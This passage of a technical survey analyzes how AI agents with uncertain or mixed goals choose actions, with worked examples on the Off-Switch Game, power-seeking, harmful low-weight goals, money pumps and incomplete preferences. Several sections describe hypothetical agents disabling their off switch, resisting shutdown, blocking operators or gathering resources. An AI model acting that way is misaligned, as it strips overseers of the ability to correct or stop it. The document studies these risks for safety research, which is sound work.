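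Bajgar and colleagues measured how much return an agent loses by being cautious, using 100 random grids of 64 squares. Each agent saw five short demonstrations by an expert and inferred a posterior over rewards. Some agents then maximized the average return, and others maximized the return in the worst tenth of cases under the posterior. Returns are scaled so that 0 matches random behavior and 100 matches the best policy for the true reward. The last two columns use the posterior from the most accurate method.

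| Policy | Return under the true reward | Average under the posterior | Average in the worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bajgar and colleagues' method, average | 70.8 | 106.4 | 49.0 |
| Bajgar and colleagues' method, cautious | 66.9 | 89.6 | 49.7 |
| Slower, more accurate method, average | 75.4 | 112.1 | 59.9 |
| Slower, more accurate method, cautious | 75.8 | 107.7 | 62.1 |
| Best policy for the true reward | 100.0 | 64.0 | −4.1 |

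Caution lowered the average under the posterior by 4% with the accurate method and by 16% with the approximate one. It improved the worst tenth by less than the standard errors, so it helped little here. How well an agent can estimate the worst case depends on the accuracy of its posterior, and the extremes of a posterior are harder to approximate than its average.

The last row shows why a cautious agent can miss the best policy. The demonstrations covered at most 25 of the 64 squares. The best policy for the true reward goes through squares that the expert never visited, where the posterior gives some probability to large losses. Under the agent's posterior, that policy did far worse in the worst tenth of cases than the two cautious policies, which scored 49.7 and 62.1.

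Caution also depends on which goals are in the set. Suppose the coin level has a third candidate goal under which the slow route is worth −1 and the other routes are worth 0. The slow route's lowest payoff is now −1, so a worst-case agent no longer takes it, even if the third goal has a weight of one in a billion. Someone has to decide which goals are too improbable to count, and that decision can change which route the agent takes.

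Krasheninnikov and colleagues face a version of this problem when they combine two conflicting sources of evidence about what a user wants. A broad set of candidate goals is more likely to include the right one but gives the agent less guidance, and if the set is broad enough, the agent does nothing. The researchers therefore want the candidates to agree on a behavior whenever both sources recommend it. But if both sources are wrong about something, the agent has discarded the goals that could have helped it notice the mistake.

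No rule for combining goals can protect the agent from mistakes if the right goal has no weight. Suppose the developers wanted the agent to get the coin but also to keep off a flower bed, which did not appear in training. If the slow route crosses the flower bed and neither candidate goal gives flowers any value, then averaging, worst-case planning and minimax regret all send the agent through the flowers. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the same can happen when the robot's description of the world is too crude. If their robot could describe each square only by its red, green and blue values, and its rewards had to be weighted sums of these, probably no reward function it could consider would match what the designer wanted.

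### A harmful goal with a small weight

Suppose training leaves the agent with a harmful third goal that has a weight of 0.001, while the coin and exit goals share the remaining 0.999 in a ratio of three to two. Under the harmful goal, pulling a lever is worth S and everything else is worth 0. Under the other two goals, pulling the lever is worth 0. The agent plays 10,000 episodes and gets no feedback about its goal.

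If the agent draws one goal for the whole deployment, the probability that it ever pulls the lever is 0.1%. If it draws a new goal in each of 10,000 episodes, that probability rises to 1 − 0.999^10,000, or 99.995%. An averaging agent gives the slow route a score of 0.999 × 0.7 ≈ 0.7 and the lever a score of 0.001 × S, so it pulls the lever only if S is more than about 700.

| Rule | Pulls the lever at least once | Average number of pulls |
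|---|---|---|
| Committed sampling, one draw for the deployment | 0.1% | 10 |
| Committed sampling, a new draw in each episode | 99.995% | 10 |
| Voting rule | Never | 0 |
| Averaging, S below about 700 | Never | 0 |
| Averaging, S above about 700 | Always | 10,000 |
| Minimax regret, S above 1 | Always | 10,000 |

The two kinds of sampler pull the lever equally often on average, so they are equally bad if each pull does the same small amount of damage. If a single pull is a catastrophe, drawing a goal once is about 1,000 times safer than drawing repeatedly. Keeping the probability of a catastrophe below 1% over 10,000 separate draws would require the harmful goal's weight to be about one in a million or less.

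Averaging protects against a harmful goal only if that goal's stakes are limited on a common scale, for example by the rewards recorded in training. The protection is greater if the lever scores negatively under the other goals. If it scored −1 under both, S would have to be above about 1,700 for averaging to favor it.

The cautious rules do badly here because they ignore weights. Under the harmful goal, every route is worth 0, so the lowest payoff of every option in the level is 0, and worst-case planning does not favor the slow route over the lever. Minimax regret does worse, because it makes the agent pull the lever every time once S is above 1. Leaving the lever alone then has a regret of S under the harmful goal, while pulling it has a regret of only 1 under the others. This happens even though the agent gives the harmful goal a probability of only 0.001.

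### Keeping options open

An agent that doesn't know which goal is right may try to keep all of them achievable. Some people see this as a safety benefit, because the agent avoids irreversible damage. Others worry that the agent will gather resources.

An agent may have reason to avoid being turned off even when it is certain of its goal. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) proves that in a range of environments, most reward functions have an optimal policy that keeps the agent's options open and avoids deactivation. Suppose one corridor leads to a single outcome, in which the agent is off, and another leads to three different outcomes. If a goal gives each outcome a random score, the best outcome is in the second corridor three times out of four. The same reasoning applies to an averaging agent that can't learn more about its goal, since it behaves as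 though it had one fixed reward. But the theorem is about the proportion of possible reward functions, and training may not produce them in those proportions.

Uncertainty gives an agent another reason to keep its options open if it expects to learn more about its goal. Suppose the coin and the exit are behind separate locked doors, both keys are at the start, and carrying the second key lowers the agent's reward by 0.1 because it takes extra time. There is no slow route.

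| Agent | Takes | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Certain that the coin is right | Coin key | 1 |
| Uncertain, will learn the right goal at the doors | Both keys | 0.9, against 0.6 with the coin key only |
| Uncertain, will learn nothing | Coin key | 0.6, against 0.5 with both keys |

The third agent is as uncertain as the second, but it gains nothing from another key. With ten possible goals and ten doors, an agent that expected to learn its goal might collect ten keys, if each took little enough effort to get. So an uncertain agent can take more resources than a certain one, but only when it expects to learn more about its goal.

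Turner describes a game of this kind, in which a human tells the AI its objective only after some time and, until then, the AI maximizes its expected performance over a range of plausible objectives. Krasheninnikov and colleagues, who also want the agent to keep every possible goal achievable, propose that it choose the action with the highest value of

expected return − λ × expected loss of options

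The loss of options under a goal is how much less of that goal the agent could achieve after the action than after doing nothing, and λ sets how heavily this loss is penalized. Destroying the exit key reduces what the agent can achieve under the exit goal from 1 to 0, an expected loss of 0.4. Krasheninnikov and colleagues apply the penalty to single actions instead of whole plans, so the agent can start a risky plan, stop before the irreversible step, and get more information about its goal.

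Their penalty counts only losses, so it doesn't discourage the agent from picking up extra keys. Turner's own method, attainable utility preservation, penalizes the agent for any change in its ability to complete other tasks, so it discourages gains too. The difference matters if other people need the keys, because an agent that keeps its own options open may limit what they can do.

### Accepting correction

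An agent that is uncertain about its goal might also have a reason to let people correct it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyzes a game between a human and a robot that wants to maximize the human's utility but doesn't know exactly what that utility is. The robot has a plan and three possible moves. It can carry out the plan at once, bypassing the off switch. It can switch itself off, which has a utility of 0. Or it can propose the plan and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

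Suppose the robot believes that the plan is worth +1 to the human with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If the human knows what the plan is worth and never makes mistakes, she allows it only when it is good and otherwise switches the robot off, so waiting for her decision is worth 0.6, which is 0.4 more than acting at once. *The Off-Switch Game* proves that waiting is never worse with a perfectly rational human, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad.

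The robot's incentive to defer disappears once it has nothing left to learn. In the game, if the probability that the plan is good is p, and p is at least 0.5, acting at once is worth 2p − 1 and waiting is worth p, so the advantage of waiting is 1 − p. That advantage is only 0.01 when p is 0.99, and zero when p is 1.

Human error can cancel a small advantage from waiting. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, waiting is worth p − e, and the robot prefers it to acting at once only if e is less than 1 − p, the robot's own chance of being wrong. At p = 0.6 the robot will defer to someone who errs less than 40% of the time, but at p = 0.99 the limit is 1%. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and their co-authors give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the toddler switch it off.

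They also analyze a human who errs mostly when little is at stake. If the robot's belief about the plan's value follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting is

σ² × (average responsiveness of the human) − |μ| × P(correction)

Responsiveness is how quickly the human's probability of allowing the plan rises with the plan's value. A correction is any decision by the human that goes against the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty. The second term is what the robot would lose if the human's corrections were unrelated to the plan's value.

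In simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made it defer more but achieve less, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

*The Off-Switch Game* also assumes that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information. Suppose the robot could disable the switch, learn the plan's value another way, losing 0.05 in value to do so, and then decide for itself. At p = 0.6, this is worth 0.6 − 0.05 = 0.55. Waiting for a human who errs 10% of the time is worth 0.5, so the robot disables the switch even though it is very uncertain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

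The result depends on what the weights mean as well as on how large they are. In the game, they are the robot's beliefs about what the human wants. If an agent is instead certain that it values the coin and the exit in proportions of 0.6 and 0.4, the same plan is worth 0.2 to it. If the human allows the plan 60% of the time, waiting is worth only 0.12, so the agent acts at once. An agent that has sampled the coin goal and committed to it also acts at once, because it values the plan at 1 and waiting at 0.6.

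A robot that minimizes its largest regret can keep deferring for longer than the robot in the game. With p = 0.99 and a human who errs 5% of the time, the robot in the game prefers to act, since acting is worth 0.98 and waiting 0.94. The regret-minimizing robot prefers to wait, because waiting has an expected regret of 0.05 whether the plan is good or bad, while acting has a regret of 1 if the plan is bad. It would wait however close p was to 1, as long as it still considered the bad outcome possible. This makes it easier to correct, but it would also defer to the toddler.

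### Asking when the candidates disagree

In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that questions to the designer will be key to dealing with a badly specified reward. Cohen and colleagues offer a precise rule for when an imitator should ask. It keeps a posterior over possible demonstrators and does the following at each step:

1. Rank the candidates by weight. Keep each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and those ranked above it.
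2. Give each action the lowest probability that any of the remaining candidates gives it.
3. Choose an action with these probabilities, and use whatever probability is left over to ask the demonstrator to act.

In the coin example, the coin network steps left with probability 0.9 and the exit network with probability 0.2. The lower of the two probabilities is 0.2 for left and 0.1 for right, so the agent acts on its own 30% of the time and asks the other 70%. If both networks stepped left with probability 0.9, the lower probabilities would add up to 1 and the agent would never ask.

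Asking the demonstrator also settles the disagreement between the networks. With α = 0.01, if the demonstrator steps left three times in a row, the exit network's weight falls from 0.4 to 0.007. That network then drops off the list, and the agent follows the coin network without asking.

This rule handles the harmful goal well. Suppose a harmful network with a weight of 0.001 would pull the lever and the other networks never would. If α is 0.001 or less, the harmful network is on the list, but the lowest probability for the lever is still 0, so the agent never pulls it on its own. The harmful network can only make the agent ask more often. If α is larger, the agent ignores the harmful network. Under minimax regret, the same network could determine what the agent does.

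Cohen and colleagues prove that the true demonstrator stays on the list forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its starting weight. If the coin network is the true demonstrator, then with α = 0.01 and w = 0.6, this is 98.3%. As long as the true demonstrator is on the list, the agent never takes an action by itself with a higher probability than the demonstrator would. The agent also asks less and less often, since the expected sum of the cubes of its probabilities of asking is at most

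(number of actions) × (24/w + 12) / α³

For the coin example, the bound is about 100 million. Because the bound is finite, the questions eventually become rare, but a developer can't use a bound this large to predict when. Cohen and colleagues don't know whether they could improve its dependence on α.

In practice the agent may need to ask far fewer questions. In one simulation, a travel agent's assistant recommended restaurants to three fussy clients, who would quit if the recommendations clearly didn't match their tastes. The assistant started with 531,441 possible models of the travel agent. Over 32,768 steps, about three-eighths of which called for a recommendation, it asked an average of about 487 questions. No client quit in any of the 20 runs. The setup was favorable because the true travel agent was one of the models and the clients' tastes never changed.

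The guarantees depend on several assumptions:

- The true demonstrator has to be among the candidates. If every candidate shares the same mistake, they agree and the agent doesn't ask.
- Someone has to set α well below the true demonstrator's starting weight, which is unknown. Cohen and colleagues offer no general method for estimating it.
- The demonstrator has to be available whenever the agent asks.
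- For the strongest results, an action must have the same effect whether the agent or the demonstrator takes it.

The rule also compares the networks' actions without considering the payoffs. If two networks would go around a pillar on different sides and both ways are equally good, the agent asks anyway. If both networks choose the same step while pursuing different goals, it doesn't ask, even if that step leads to a place where the goals conflict and the agent can't turn back.

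## Whether mixed goals make an agent incoherent or exploitable

An agent with mixed goals may want an item now and want to get rid of it a moment later. A trader who notices this can charge the agent each time it changes its mind. *Choice incoherence* is a pattern of choices that no single fixed utility function would produce. Some incoherent agents can't be exploited this way, and those that can be have several ways to prevent it, including averaging their goals.

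### The axioms behind expected utility

Harsanyi's argument for averaging, described earlier, depends on John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's four axioms about an agent's preferences over gambles. A gamble gives each of several outcomes some probability, so a guaranteed outcome also counts as a gamble.

| Axiom | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two gambles, the agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them |
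| Transitivity | If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C |
| Continuity | If it prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is better than B and another is worse than B |
| Independence | If it likes A at least as much as B, this stays true after one mixes the same chance of C into both |

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms exactly when it ranks gambles by the expected value of some utility function. An agent that averages its goals with fixed weights does this, with the averaged reward as its utility function.

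The voting rule can make an agent's preferences intransitive. With the three goals from earlier, which rank the options A > B > C, B > C > A, and C > A > B, the agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

An agent that strictly prefers to randomize violates independence. Suppose the slow route in the coin level is closed, and the agent would rather take the coin route with probability 0.6 and the exit route with probability 0.4 than take either for certain. By completeness, it likes one of the routes at least as much as the other. Suppose this is the coin route. By independence, the agent likes the gamble at least as much if the 0.4 chance of the exit route is replaced with a 0.4 chance of the coin route. But the agent then takes the coin route for certain, so it likes that at least as much as the original gamble, which contradicts the assumption. The same reasoning works if the agent's favorite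 is the exit route. An agent that satisfies the axioms may therefore randomize when it is indifferent, but it never strictly prefers to.

Two rules from earlier sections do rank the draw above either route alone, which scores 0 under both. The draw scores about 0.51 under Nash bargaining. It scores 0.4 under worst-case planning, if a gamble is valued by its expected payoff under each goal.

A committed sampler randomizes, but it has no preference for randomizing. Once it has drawn the coin goal, its preferences satisfy all four axioms. Nor is it indifferent between the two routes before the draw. If the coin route's payoff rose from 1 to 1.01, an agent that had been indifferent would take the coin route every time, but the sampler would still take the exit route 40% of the time. Its choices are coherent while it keeps one goal but incoherent across draws.

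### A hundred offers to swap

Suppose the agent holds one of two items. Item X is worth 1 under the coin goal and 0 under the exit goal, and item Y is worth the reverse. The weights are still 0.6 and 0.4. A trader makes 100 successive offers to swap the agent's item for the other one, each for a fee worth 0.01 under both goals. The agent gets value only from the item it holds at the end. It starts with X and considers each offer by itself.

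An agent that resamples draws a goal for each offer and leaves with the item that goal prefers. It starts with X, so it pays at the first offer with probability 0.4. At each of the 99 later offers, it pays if the new goal differs from the previous one, which happens with probability 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48. On average it pays 0.4 + 99 × 0.48 = 47.9 fees.

| Rule | Average number of fees |
|---|---|
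| Averaging | 0 |
| Voting rule | 0 |
| Committed sampling, one draw for all offers | 0.4 |
| Committed sampling, a new draw every ten offers | 4.7 |
| Resampling | 47.9 |
| Context switching, lamp always lit | 0 |
| Context switching, lamp lit at random 60% of the time | 47.9 |
| Context switching, trader flips the lamp before each offer | 100 |

Starting with Y would change each figure by at most one fee.

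The resampling agent does worse under both goals than an agent that commits to one draw. It ends with X 60% of the time, so its expected score is 0.6 − 0.48 = 0.12 for the coin goal and 0.4 − 0.48 = −0.08 for the exit goal. The committed agent scores about 0.60 and 0.40, because it is just as likely to end with each item but pays almost nothing in fees. Each trade still looks good to the resampling agent when it makes it, because it gains 1 under the goal it has just drawn for a fee of 0.01. A trader could raise the fee to almost 1, and the agent would lose nearly 48.

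An ensemble of networks, each of which always picks the item its own goal favors, behaves like the resampler if the ensemble's weights are frozen. If the weights update on the agent's own actions, the first choice shows which network is in control, and the ensemble pays at most one fee.

The voting rule is safe here only because there are two items. With three items and the cyclic goals above, the trader could offer C for A, then B for C, then A for B. Each swap is an improvement under two of the three goals, so the agent would accept it. After three swaps the agent has its original item back and is 0.03 poorer, which is worse under all three goals. The trader can repeat the cycle, so after 100 offers the agent has paid 100 fees.

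### When a context switcher's payments are a loss

If the trader controls the lamp, the agent with the lamp gate pays 100 fees, totaling 1.00. Whether this is a waste depends on what the agent gets in return.

Suppose the items paid off after every offer instead of only at the end, with X paying 1 when the lamp is lit and Y paying 1 when it is dark. The lamp changes before each offer, so the agent pays 0.01 to swap each time and then receives 1. Over 100 offers it nets 99, while an agent that kept X throughout would make 50. The trader sells the swapping agent something it values in each context, as a shop does when it sells someone an umbrella in the rain and a sunhat the next day.

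The result is different if the agent is scored only once, at the end, by the item it holds and the state of the lamp. After 100 flips, a lamp that started lit is lit again. An agent that refused every offer would still have X and score 1. The agent that paid each time also ends with X but has spent 1.00, so it scores 0. An agent that planned ahead to maximize U, the function of context and outcome from the section on context switching, would avoid this loss.

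An agent that pursues whichever goal the lamp currently selects will also pay to stop the lamp from changing, as described earlier. Suppose it holds X, the lamp is lit, and one flip and one offer remain. It foresees that it will swap X for Y in the dark, so the trader can charge it up to 1.01 just to leave the lamp lit. The agent that maximizes U would pay at most 0.01, the cost of swapping after the flip.

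None of this is a loss if the agent enjoys swapping. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) points out that expected utility can trivially describe any behavior if utilities apply to whole histories or depend on the context. John Wentworth gives a more natural case in *Why Subagents?*, a 2019 essay on agents without a single utility function. A traveler prefers New York to Boston when coming from Washington, and Boston to New York when coming from Philadelphia. The inconsistency disappears if "New York from Washington" and "New York from Philadelphia" count as different outcomes.

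Such a description helps only if there is independent reason to think the agent cares about the difference. If the developers wanted the agent to end up with X and never meant the lamp to matter, they have lost 100 fees, even if the agent got what it wanted every time.

### Garrabrant's case for randomizing

Garrabrant rejects the independence axiom because he thinks an agent should be fair to the different goals within it. His example treats a married couple, Alice and Bob, as one agent. Alice wants to move to Atlanta and Bob to Boston, and they would choose Boston because Bob's preference is much stronger. Then Bob learns that he has an 80% chance of a job offer in California, which would be far better for him than either city but about the same as Boston for Alice. The couple decides to take the job if it comes and otherwise to move to Atlanta, because the chance of the job already makes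 Bob's expected outcome very good.

Garrabrant gives no payoffs, so the ones below are invented to fit his story. The couple chooses the plan with the highest product of Alice's and Bob's expected payoffs, which is Nash bargaining with equal weights.

| Plan | Alice | Bob | Product | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.40 |
| Boston | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.14 | 0.45 |
| California if possible, otherwise Atlanta | 0.28 | 0.84 | 0.24 | 0.56 |
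| California if possible, otherwise Boston | 0.20 | 0.94 | 0.19 | 0.57 |

California is worth 0.2 to Alice and 1 to Bob. The product of their utilities favors Boston over Atlanta when these are the only options, but mixing the same chance of California into both reverses the preference. This violates independence. The average favors Boston in both cases.

A coin level shows the same effect. Suppose the slow route is closed, and in half of all levels a fallen rock also blocks the exit route, so the agent can only go for the coin. An agent that wants to reach the coin in exactly 60% of levels overall has to choose it in only 20% of the levels where both routes are open, since 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. If the rock never fell, it would choose the coin in 60% of levels. Its choice in an open level therefore depends on how often the exit is blocked in other levels.

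A trader could try to exploit this after the couple has chosen the plan that ends in Atlanta and learned that there is no job, by offering to send them to Boston instead for a penny. Garrabrant says they would refuse, because they follow the policy they chose before they knew whether the job would come, and that policy already took into account how well Bob would do in California. If they instead compared only the two cities, they would pay. They would end up with the plan that ends in Boston, minus a penny in the case where Bob gets no offer, which is worse for both of them than choosing that plan at the start.

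This defense works, but it requires the couple to act on possibilities they now know to be false. Garrabrant goes further and suggests that a couple who never discussed the matter beforehand should work out what they would have agreed to and do that. An agent in an unfamiliar situation would need a lot of computation to do this, and the answer would depend on how far back it imagines the agreement being made.

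One reply is that the couple doesn't violate independence if their utility function depends on whether Bob got the offer. They would then value Atlanta above Boston in the case where he didn't, just as the lamp agent values the exit above the coin in the dark. Supporters of this reply find it odd that an agent's preferences over cities should depend on its own past beliefs. But knowing that Bob got no offer isn't enough to predict the couple's choice. With the payoffs above, they go to Atlanta if the chance of an offer was more than 6.25% and to Boston if it was less. The utility function would therefore also have to include the old probability, and a function that can include anything of this kind no longer restricts the couple's behavior.

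Another reply uses Harsanyi's theorem, which says that if the couple's choices satisfy the axioms and respect what both of them prefer, the couple must maximize a weighted sum of their two utilities. On this view, the product is a procedure for settling disputes, not a preference of the couple, and calling it an alternative kind of rationality is confusing. But the theorem assumes independence, so it can't show that someone who rejects independence is wrong.

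A more practical objection is that Bob could go to Boston and compensate Alice, which may leave both better off than Atlanta or a coin toss would. Garrabrant agrees that this is better where possible, but he chose a large decision as his example because compensation may not be possible there. In the coin level, the slow route works like compensation, and an agent using Nash bargaining takes it instead of randomizing.

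Fairness to a spouse is also easier to justify than fairness to a goal that training left in a network. But separate agents can have a selfish reason to randomize. Suppose two equally strong AI systems consider merging instead of fighting. One succeeds only if it turns 60% of some stock of metal into paper clips, and the other only if it turns 60% into staples. A merged system that maximized the average would always pursue whichever goal was slightly more likely to succeed, so the system with the other goal would refuse to merge. Both could accept a fair coin toss to choose the merged system's goal. After the toss, the merged system has one goal and satisfies every axiom, as a committed sampler does after its draw.

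### From exploitable to coherent, premise by premise

Many writers on AI safety have argued that advanced agents will become coherent whatever goals training gives them. The usual argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Unless an agent behaves as though it maximizes expected utility, it is liable to follow a dominated strategy, meaning one that leaves it worse off in some respect it cares about and better off in none.
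2. Sufficiently advanced artificial agents will not follow dominated strategies.
3. Sufficiently advanced artificial agents will therefore behave as though they maximize expected utility.

Writers often add that such agents will gather resources and resist shutdown. If the argument works, a resampling agent will eventually become an agent with one fixed utility function.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley rejects the premise about dominated strategies. He found that none of the "coherence theorems" others had cited for it supports it. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem connects the axioms to expected utility but doesn't address exploitation. Dutch book theorems concern guaranteed losses for agents whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability, but they don't limit what an agent wants. The complete class theorem concerns dominated policies, but it assumes that preferences are complete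 and transitive.

The remaining arguments are *money-pump arguments*, which describe a series of trades that would leave an agent with nothing to show for its payments. Thornley points out that these are not theorems, because they depend on assumptions about how the agent responds to the trades. One critic answered with a small theorem. Suppose that for any two states of the world there is an amount the agent would pay to move from one to the other, negative if it would have to be paid. Suppose also that no round trip makes the agent pay in total. Then an agent that would pay to move from state A to state B, and from B to C, must demand payment to move from C back to A, or the round trip would cost it money.

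The proof is correct, but it assumes the agent's prices stay the same over time, so it doesn't cover the resampling agent, whose prices for X and Y change with every draw. It also rules out only cycles, and it assumes completeness by giving every pair of states a price. Thornley and his critic ended up agreeing on this, and disagreed mainly about whether earlier writers had made an error or only left out an assumption.

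*Absolutist AI* (2023), which considers systems with absolute constraints on their behavior, similarly notes that an agent with incomplete preferences may follow a dominated strategy, but nobody has shown that it must, and that the money pumps for the other axioms assume completeness. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) likewise identifies Gustafsson's money-pump arguments as the most extensive and concludes that rationality doesn't require coherence.

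The premise about advanced agents is also open to question. An agent loses money only if someone offers it the right trades, and training may never include those trades. *Absolutist AI* adds that the argument assumes training rewards only outcomes, whereas developers can also reward a system for how it acts. *Beyond Preferences* cites a proof that for a large class of utility functions, no agent can compute the coherent choice in reasonable time, so even strong pressure toward coherence would produce only an approximation of it.

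An agent that is losing money may also see no reason to change, because it wanted each trade when it made it. For example, someone might pay a penny in total to switch from mushroom pizza to pineapple, then to onion, then back to mushroom. To see the penny as a mistake, they would have to judge the three trades together, and a resampling agent has no single goal to judge them by.

If the resampling agent did reform itself, it would probably commit to one goal rather than start averaging. Suppose it considers reforming while following the exit goal. Averaging would make it keep X, which is worthless under that goal, so by that goal's standard it should make the goal permanent. It would then pay at most one fee and satisfy every axiom. A committed agent and an averaging agent are equally hard to exploit, so we can't use the argument from exploitation to predict which of the two a mixture would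 turn into, or which goal a committed agent would keep.

Even if the conclusion is true, it is weak unless we know what the utility function rewards. A function that rewards legal chess moves can make an agent coherent but gives it no reason to acquire a factory. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, Bales examines the argument as it applies to advanced AI and similarly concludes that a formal model of how a system decides sometimes matters less than what goals, if any, the system is likely to develop.

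### Agents that decline to rank some options

Completeness is the axiom that an agent with conflicting goals has the most obvious reason to break. The coin goal favors X and the exit goal favors Y, so an agent could have no preference between X and Y and make only trades that are no worse by either goal. Offered the 100 trades, it would keep X and pay nothing.

An agent can lack a preference between two items without being indifferent between them. If it is indifferent, adding any small bonus to one item makes it prefer that item. In Thornley's example, someone who can't rank a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be unable to rank them after a dollar is added to the egg. Similarly, the agent that holds Y refuses X, even when X comes with a bonus of 0.01.

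An agent with incomplete preferences can be money-pumped if it treats every swap between unranked options as acceptable. It may trade X for Y, then trade Y for X minus a small fee, which leaves it with less than it started with. But its preferences did not require either trade.

The agent can avoid being exploited this way by following Thornley's proposed rule of never choosing an option that is worse than one it has already turned down. Suppose it pays a fee to move from X to Y, and the trader then offers X back for another fee. Accepting would leave the agent with X minus two fees, which is worse under both goals than the X it gave up, so it refuses this offer and every later offer to go back. The rule never makes the agent act against its preferences, because it has no preference between Y minus one fee and X minus two fees. To follow the rule, the agent has to remember which options it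 has turned down.

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) turns this idea into a formal choice rule. At each decision, the agent finds the plans that are acceptable by its preferences and picks any that no other such plan strictly dominated earlier. The preferences must not contain a cycle with a strict preference in it, but they can be incomplete and even intransitive. Petersen proves that an agent following the rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. This holds when the agent knows all its future options, and also under uncertainty, including cases where the probability of an event depends on what the agent plans to do afterwards, provided it reasons backward from the end.

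Nau shows in *The shape of incomplete preferences* that dropping completeness from a standard set of axioms gives an agent described by a set of expected utilities instead of one. The agent prefers one option to another when every member of the set ranks the first higher. The utilities can depend on the state of the world, so an item may be worth more in one state than in another.

In the coin level, no route is better than another under both goals, so an agent that prefers one route to another only when both goals agree may take any of the three. If it chooses by drawing a goal at random, it becomes a committed sampler, which does worse under both goals than an agent that always takes the slow route, even though no single route is dominated. The agent avoids this only if it compares drawing a goal with its other options.

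### Committees and contracts

In *Why Subagents?*, Wentworth derived incomplete preferences in a different way, from a committee that has to agree unanimously to any change. One member likes pepperoni on a pizza and another likes mushrooms, so the committee swaps plain cheese for either topping but never one topping for the other. No trader can exploit it, although it has no utility function over pizzas. Wentworth showed that such a committee can represent any preferences without cycles. He suggested that committees of *subagents*, each with its own utility function, may be better models of people and markets than a single maximizer.

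Four years later he changed his mind. Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, argue that the members of a committee could do better by signing a contract, and that the contract would turn the committee into a single maximizer. In their example, John and David share a pizza and have these utilities:

| Topping | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

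John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they disagree about how anchovy compares with either. John vetoes a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes a swap from anchovy to pepperoni.

Suppose that half the time David and John have mushroom and are offered anchovy, and half the time they have anchovy and are offered pepperoni. If both keep their vetoes, they never trade, and David's average score is 2 and John's is 1.5. If both give up their vetoes, they end up with anchovy half the time and pepperoni half the time, and the averages rise to 2.5 and 2. They eat anchovy as often as before, but pepperoni replaces mushroom.

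When the offers aren't equally likely, the contract needs a random element. Suppose the anchovy-for-pepperoni case occurs three-quarters of the time. If David always gave up his veto, his average would fall from 2.5 to 2.25, so he wouldn't sign. But if a random draw at the signing makes him give it up with probability one-third, anchovy again stays as frequent as before, and the averages rise from 2.5 to 2.75 for David and from 1.25 to 1.5 for John.

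The draw settles which complete set of preferences the committee will have from then on, so this is a form of committed sampling. Wentworth and Lorell argue that a committee will keep making such contracts until no improvement is left, at which point it behaves like a utility maximizer. They present the argument as intuitive and list its weak points. It assumes that the members plan ahead when they sign contracts but not when they trade. The members also need to agree on which offers are likely, and the value of an item may change as time runs out. The committee must also be able to bind itself, which goals inside a trained network may not be able to do.

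Thornley wants an AI system that has no preference between being shut down earlier and later, so that it would not spend resources to cause or prevent a shutdown. This property could disappear if incomplete preferences turn into complete ones, and Wentworth and Lorell regard their result as bad news for Thornley's proposal.

Petersen answers that an agent with his rule avoids dominated plans without completing its preferences. Wentworth responds that the rule only moves the problem to the start. When the agent is switched on, it picks one of its acceptable plans, and from then on it acts as though it preferred that plan. If the shutdown button stays unpressed in that plan, the agent may stop its operators from pressing it. Petersen compares the agent to a hungry and thirsty mule that can't rank hay and water. Once the mule starts walking toward the hay, an observer can predict where it will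 go, but it could just as well have chosen the water, and may choose it next time.

Petersen also proves a limit on how complete the agent's preferences can become as it discovers previously unknown options. If its options form separate groups, and it can rank everything within a group but nothing across groups, it will always be free to choose among at least as many options as there are groups. For example, if the options are better and worse versions of X and of Y, it can always choose freely between the best X and the best Y.

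The two were partly asking different questions. Petersen's result concerns which plans the agent finds acceptable before it chooses, while an operator at the shutdown button cares about what the agent does afterwards. Petersen agrees that his rule alone doesn't guarantee safe shutdown, because Thornley's proposal has further conditions. Petersen had not yet worked out how an agent that met all of them would behave.

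Other critics argue from simplicity. They claim that for any capable agent with incomplete preferences, one can construct an equally capable agent with complete preferences, which will often be simpler. This is plausible in the trading example. The averaging agent needs only its weights, while the agent that doesn't rank X and Y needs a record of what it has turned down if it ever accepts an unranked swap. But this is a claim about which agents training tends to find, and so about the prior. It doesn't show that traders would push one agent to become the other, because they can't profit from either.

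## What tests of AI systems can show about mixed goals

Simple experiments could in principle show whether a trained system averages its goals, samples one or switches between them. Suppose an experimenter first opens only the coin route and the exit route, so that no compromise is available, and runs the same agent through the level many times. The experimenter then changes the lamp, and finally opens the slow route, which is worth 0.7 under both goals.

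### What each rule predicts

| Agent | Within one episode | Repeated runs of the same level | When the lamp changes | When the slow route opens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | Steady | Coin every time | No effect | Takes the slow route |
| Voting rule | Steady | Coin every time | No effect | No effect |
| Committed sampling, one draw in training | Steady | Same route every time | No effect | No effect |
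| Committed sampling, a new draw in each episode | Steady | Coin 60%, exit 40% | No effect | No effect |
| Resampling at every step | Wavers | Varies | No effect | No effect |
| Context switching by the lamp | Steady while the lamp stays the same | Same route if the lamp is the same | Changes route | No effect |
| One goal, with random mistakes | Wavers | Varies | No effect | No effect |

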